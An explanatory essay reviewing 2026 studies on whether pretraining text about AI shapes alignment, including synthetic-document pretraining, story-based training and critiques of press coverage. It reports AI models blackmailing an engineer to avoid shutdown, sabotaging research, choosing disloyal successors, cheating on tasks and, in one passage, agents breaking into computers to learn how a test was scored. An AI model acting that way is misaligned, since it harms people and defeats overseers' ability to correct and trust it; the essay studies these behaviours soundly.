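Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from text with most writing about AI filtered out, including passages about villains such as HAL. The filter removed about 9% of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face important decisions. The AIs behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

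The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had been post-trained and had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

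| Training text | First question set | Second question set | First set after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The second question set is the better test because the researchers generated no documents for its questions. They had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in the first set, so a model could do well or badly there by learning something close to the answers. The benefit of the aligned examples carried over to the second set, but the harm from the misaligned ones didn't.

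After post-training, the model trained on the misaligned examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily when a model has been trained on plenty of it early on.

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so neither 45% nor 51% suggests a strong preference for it. The clearest evidence of harm comes from other models that saw the misaligned documents only near the end of pretraining. They chose the misaligned action 67% to 74% of the time on the first set and 60% to 68% on the second. After post-training, they still chose it about 42% of the time on the first set, which was worse than the ordinary model. But the documents had much less effect when they were scattered through the training text, as the old stories presumably are.

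Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the aligned documents show an AI considering the harmful option and turning it down, whereas the filtered model's training data had almost no examples of an AI facing such a decision. However, the models were small and were tested on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could afford only one training run for each version.

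### Claude and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in invented workplace scenarios, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in Claude 4 and concluded that the model's safety training, which was almost entirely chat, hadn't prepared it to use tools and act by itself. The model therefore treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected an AI character to.

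In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 the chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. One would expect this if post-training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and the model stopped playing that character when the name changed. But the rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

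The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

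That last result can't be credited to the stories alone, but another comparison comes closer to isolating their effect. Adding about 12,000 stories about AIs with good "mental health", which set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations, reduced misbehaviour to between about one third and three quarters of the level reached with the other documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues think stories may help because a narrator can give a character's reasons as well as its actions. They are unsure what the stories need to contain, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

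None of this shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. The researchers infer that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but the fact that good stories help doesn't confirm this. They also reduced misbehaviour nearly to zero by training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma, and that doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused the misbehaviour.

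The press reported this inference less carefully. The News International presented it as a discovery in its headline, *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi’s role in AI self-preservation behaviors*, and GeekWeek told Polish readers in *Powtórka z Odysei Kosmicznej?* that AI learns rebellion from science fiction. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) finds it obvious that models pick up on the stories in their training data and wants to improve their "imagination diet".

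### The effect on a larger model

Two months before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result. The researchers tested the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had published on a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

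On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. That order did not hold consistently in more realistic conversations. Models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the model trained without them. The version with the bad examples did better than the version with the good ones on one test, though the good examples did better on a blackmail test. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

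OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If that's right, a story about a treacherous computer might do a model some good, roughly as writers of such stories hoped it would do for people.

Anthropic's experiments don't directly contradict OpenAI's. Anthropic used different documents, which described in detail the character it wanted, and found that the benefit of its constitutional documents lasted through further harmlessness training. OpenAI left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone, so its result doesn't show how the documents and safety training would work together. OpenAI also says that its 340 million tokens may have been too few, although Anthropic saw an improvement with far less text.

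### Reasons for not worrying

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Critics told the project that publishing such scenarios might help bring them about. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the 2026 experiments, argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which fictional robots rarely have. The project expects companies to put a growing share of their computing power into post-training, which should further weaken the influence of old text.

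In an Anthropic experiment, training on documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks made the model cheat more. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

A reader commenting on the post objected that an AI may revert to playing characters from pretraining in situations far from anything in post-training. Anthropic later gave the same explanation for the blackmail, so Claude's good conduct in ordinary conversation doesn't settle whether those characters still influence it. But the project has another reason to look for causes outside fiction. It thinks that rewarding a model for solving hard problems can itself produce a machine that treats every rule as an obstacle. The agents that broke into another organisation's computers in July 2026, apparently to find out how a test was scored, resemble that machine more than HAL.

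The project's practical arguments have held up well. One more scenario adds very little to the text that already exists, and if the problem is real, AI companies can filter or label their training data. Self-fulfilling misalignment would also be partly good news, because developers could then improve an AI by training it on stories about AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues and Anthropic have since found some evidence that this works.

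Finally, the project says that people have already failed if they switch on a superintelligence while hoping that odd details of its training text won't determine its behaviour. It compares this to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from the sum of all human writing, then begging everyone not to mention Death Valley. This is a good argument against asking novelists to stop writing stories about AI, but it is less reassuring about the companies, which might switch on such a system anyway.

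### Fiction, essays or plain reasoning

None of these experiments separates fiction from other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter removed novels along with safety research. Their synthetic documents, which OpenAI reused, included science fiction passages and film plots alongside news articles, lectures and research papers. Anthropic trained on stories alone, but these were new stories about good AIs, so the result can't show what effect the old stories about bad AIs had.

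Tice and colleagues also tried two training sets made up only of stories. One consisted of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a helpful AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. Both sets did much worse than the documents in the main experiment. The researchers point out that stories devote many words to scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply a story about Huck's raft to a decision about deceiving its developers. The result is some evidence that fiction is an inefficient way to train a model, but it isn't a fair comparison of fiction with non-fiction because the main documents also covered situations much closer to the test questions.

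The blackmail may not need a cultural explanation. In an example Anthropic published, the model reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because that would stop it from achieving its assigned goal. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had predicted that a system with almost any goal would reason this way. A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article made the same point, that machines resist being turned off in stories and in reality because resisting makes sense. The argument is also in the training text, so the model's written reasoning can't show whether it worked the argument out or imitated it. Grosse and colleagues thought imitation was the simpler explanation for the answers they studied, but those answers came from a much less capable generation of models.

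Even less is known about the early stories. *R.U.R.* and "The Machine Stops" are out of copyright in the United States and easy to find online, so most large training collections probably include them. These collections also include a century of later fiction, reviews and plot summaries that repeat the same ideas. To separate these influences, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, one without the fiction about AI and another without the non-fiction about AI, and then divide the fiction by date. This would require a lot of computing, since each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Excluding Capek's work also wouldn't remove his indirect influence, because the model would still learn from writers who had read him.
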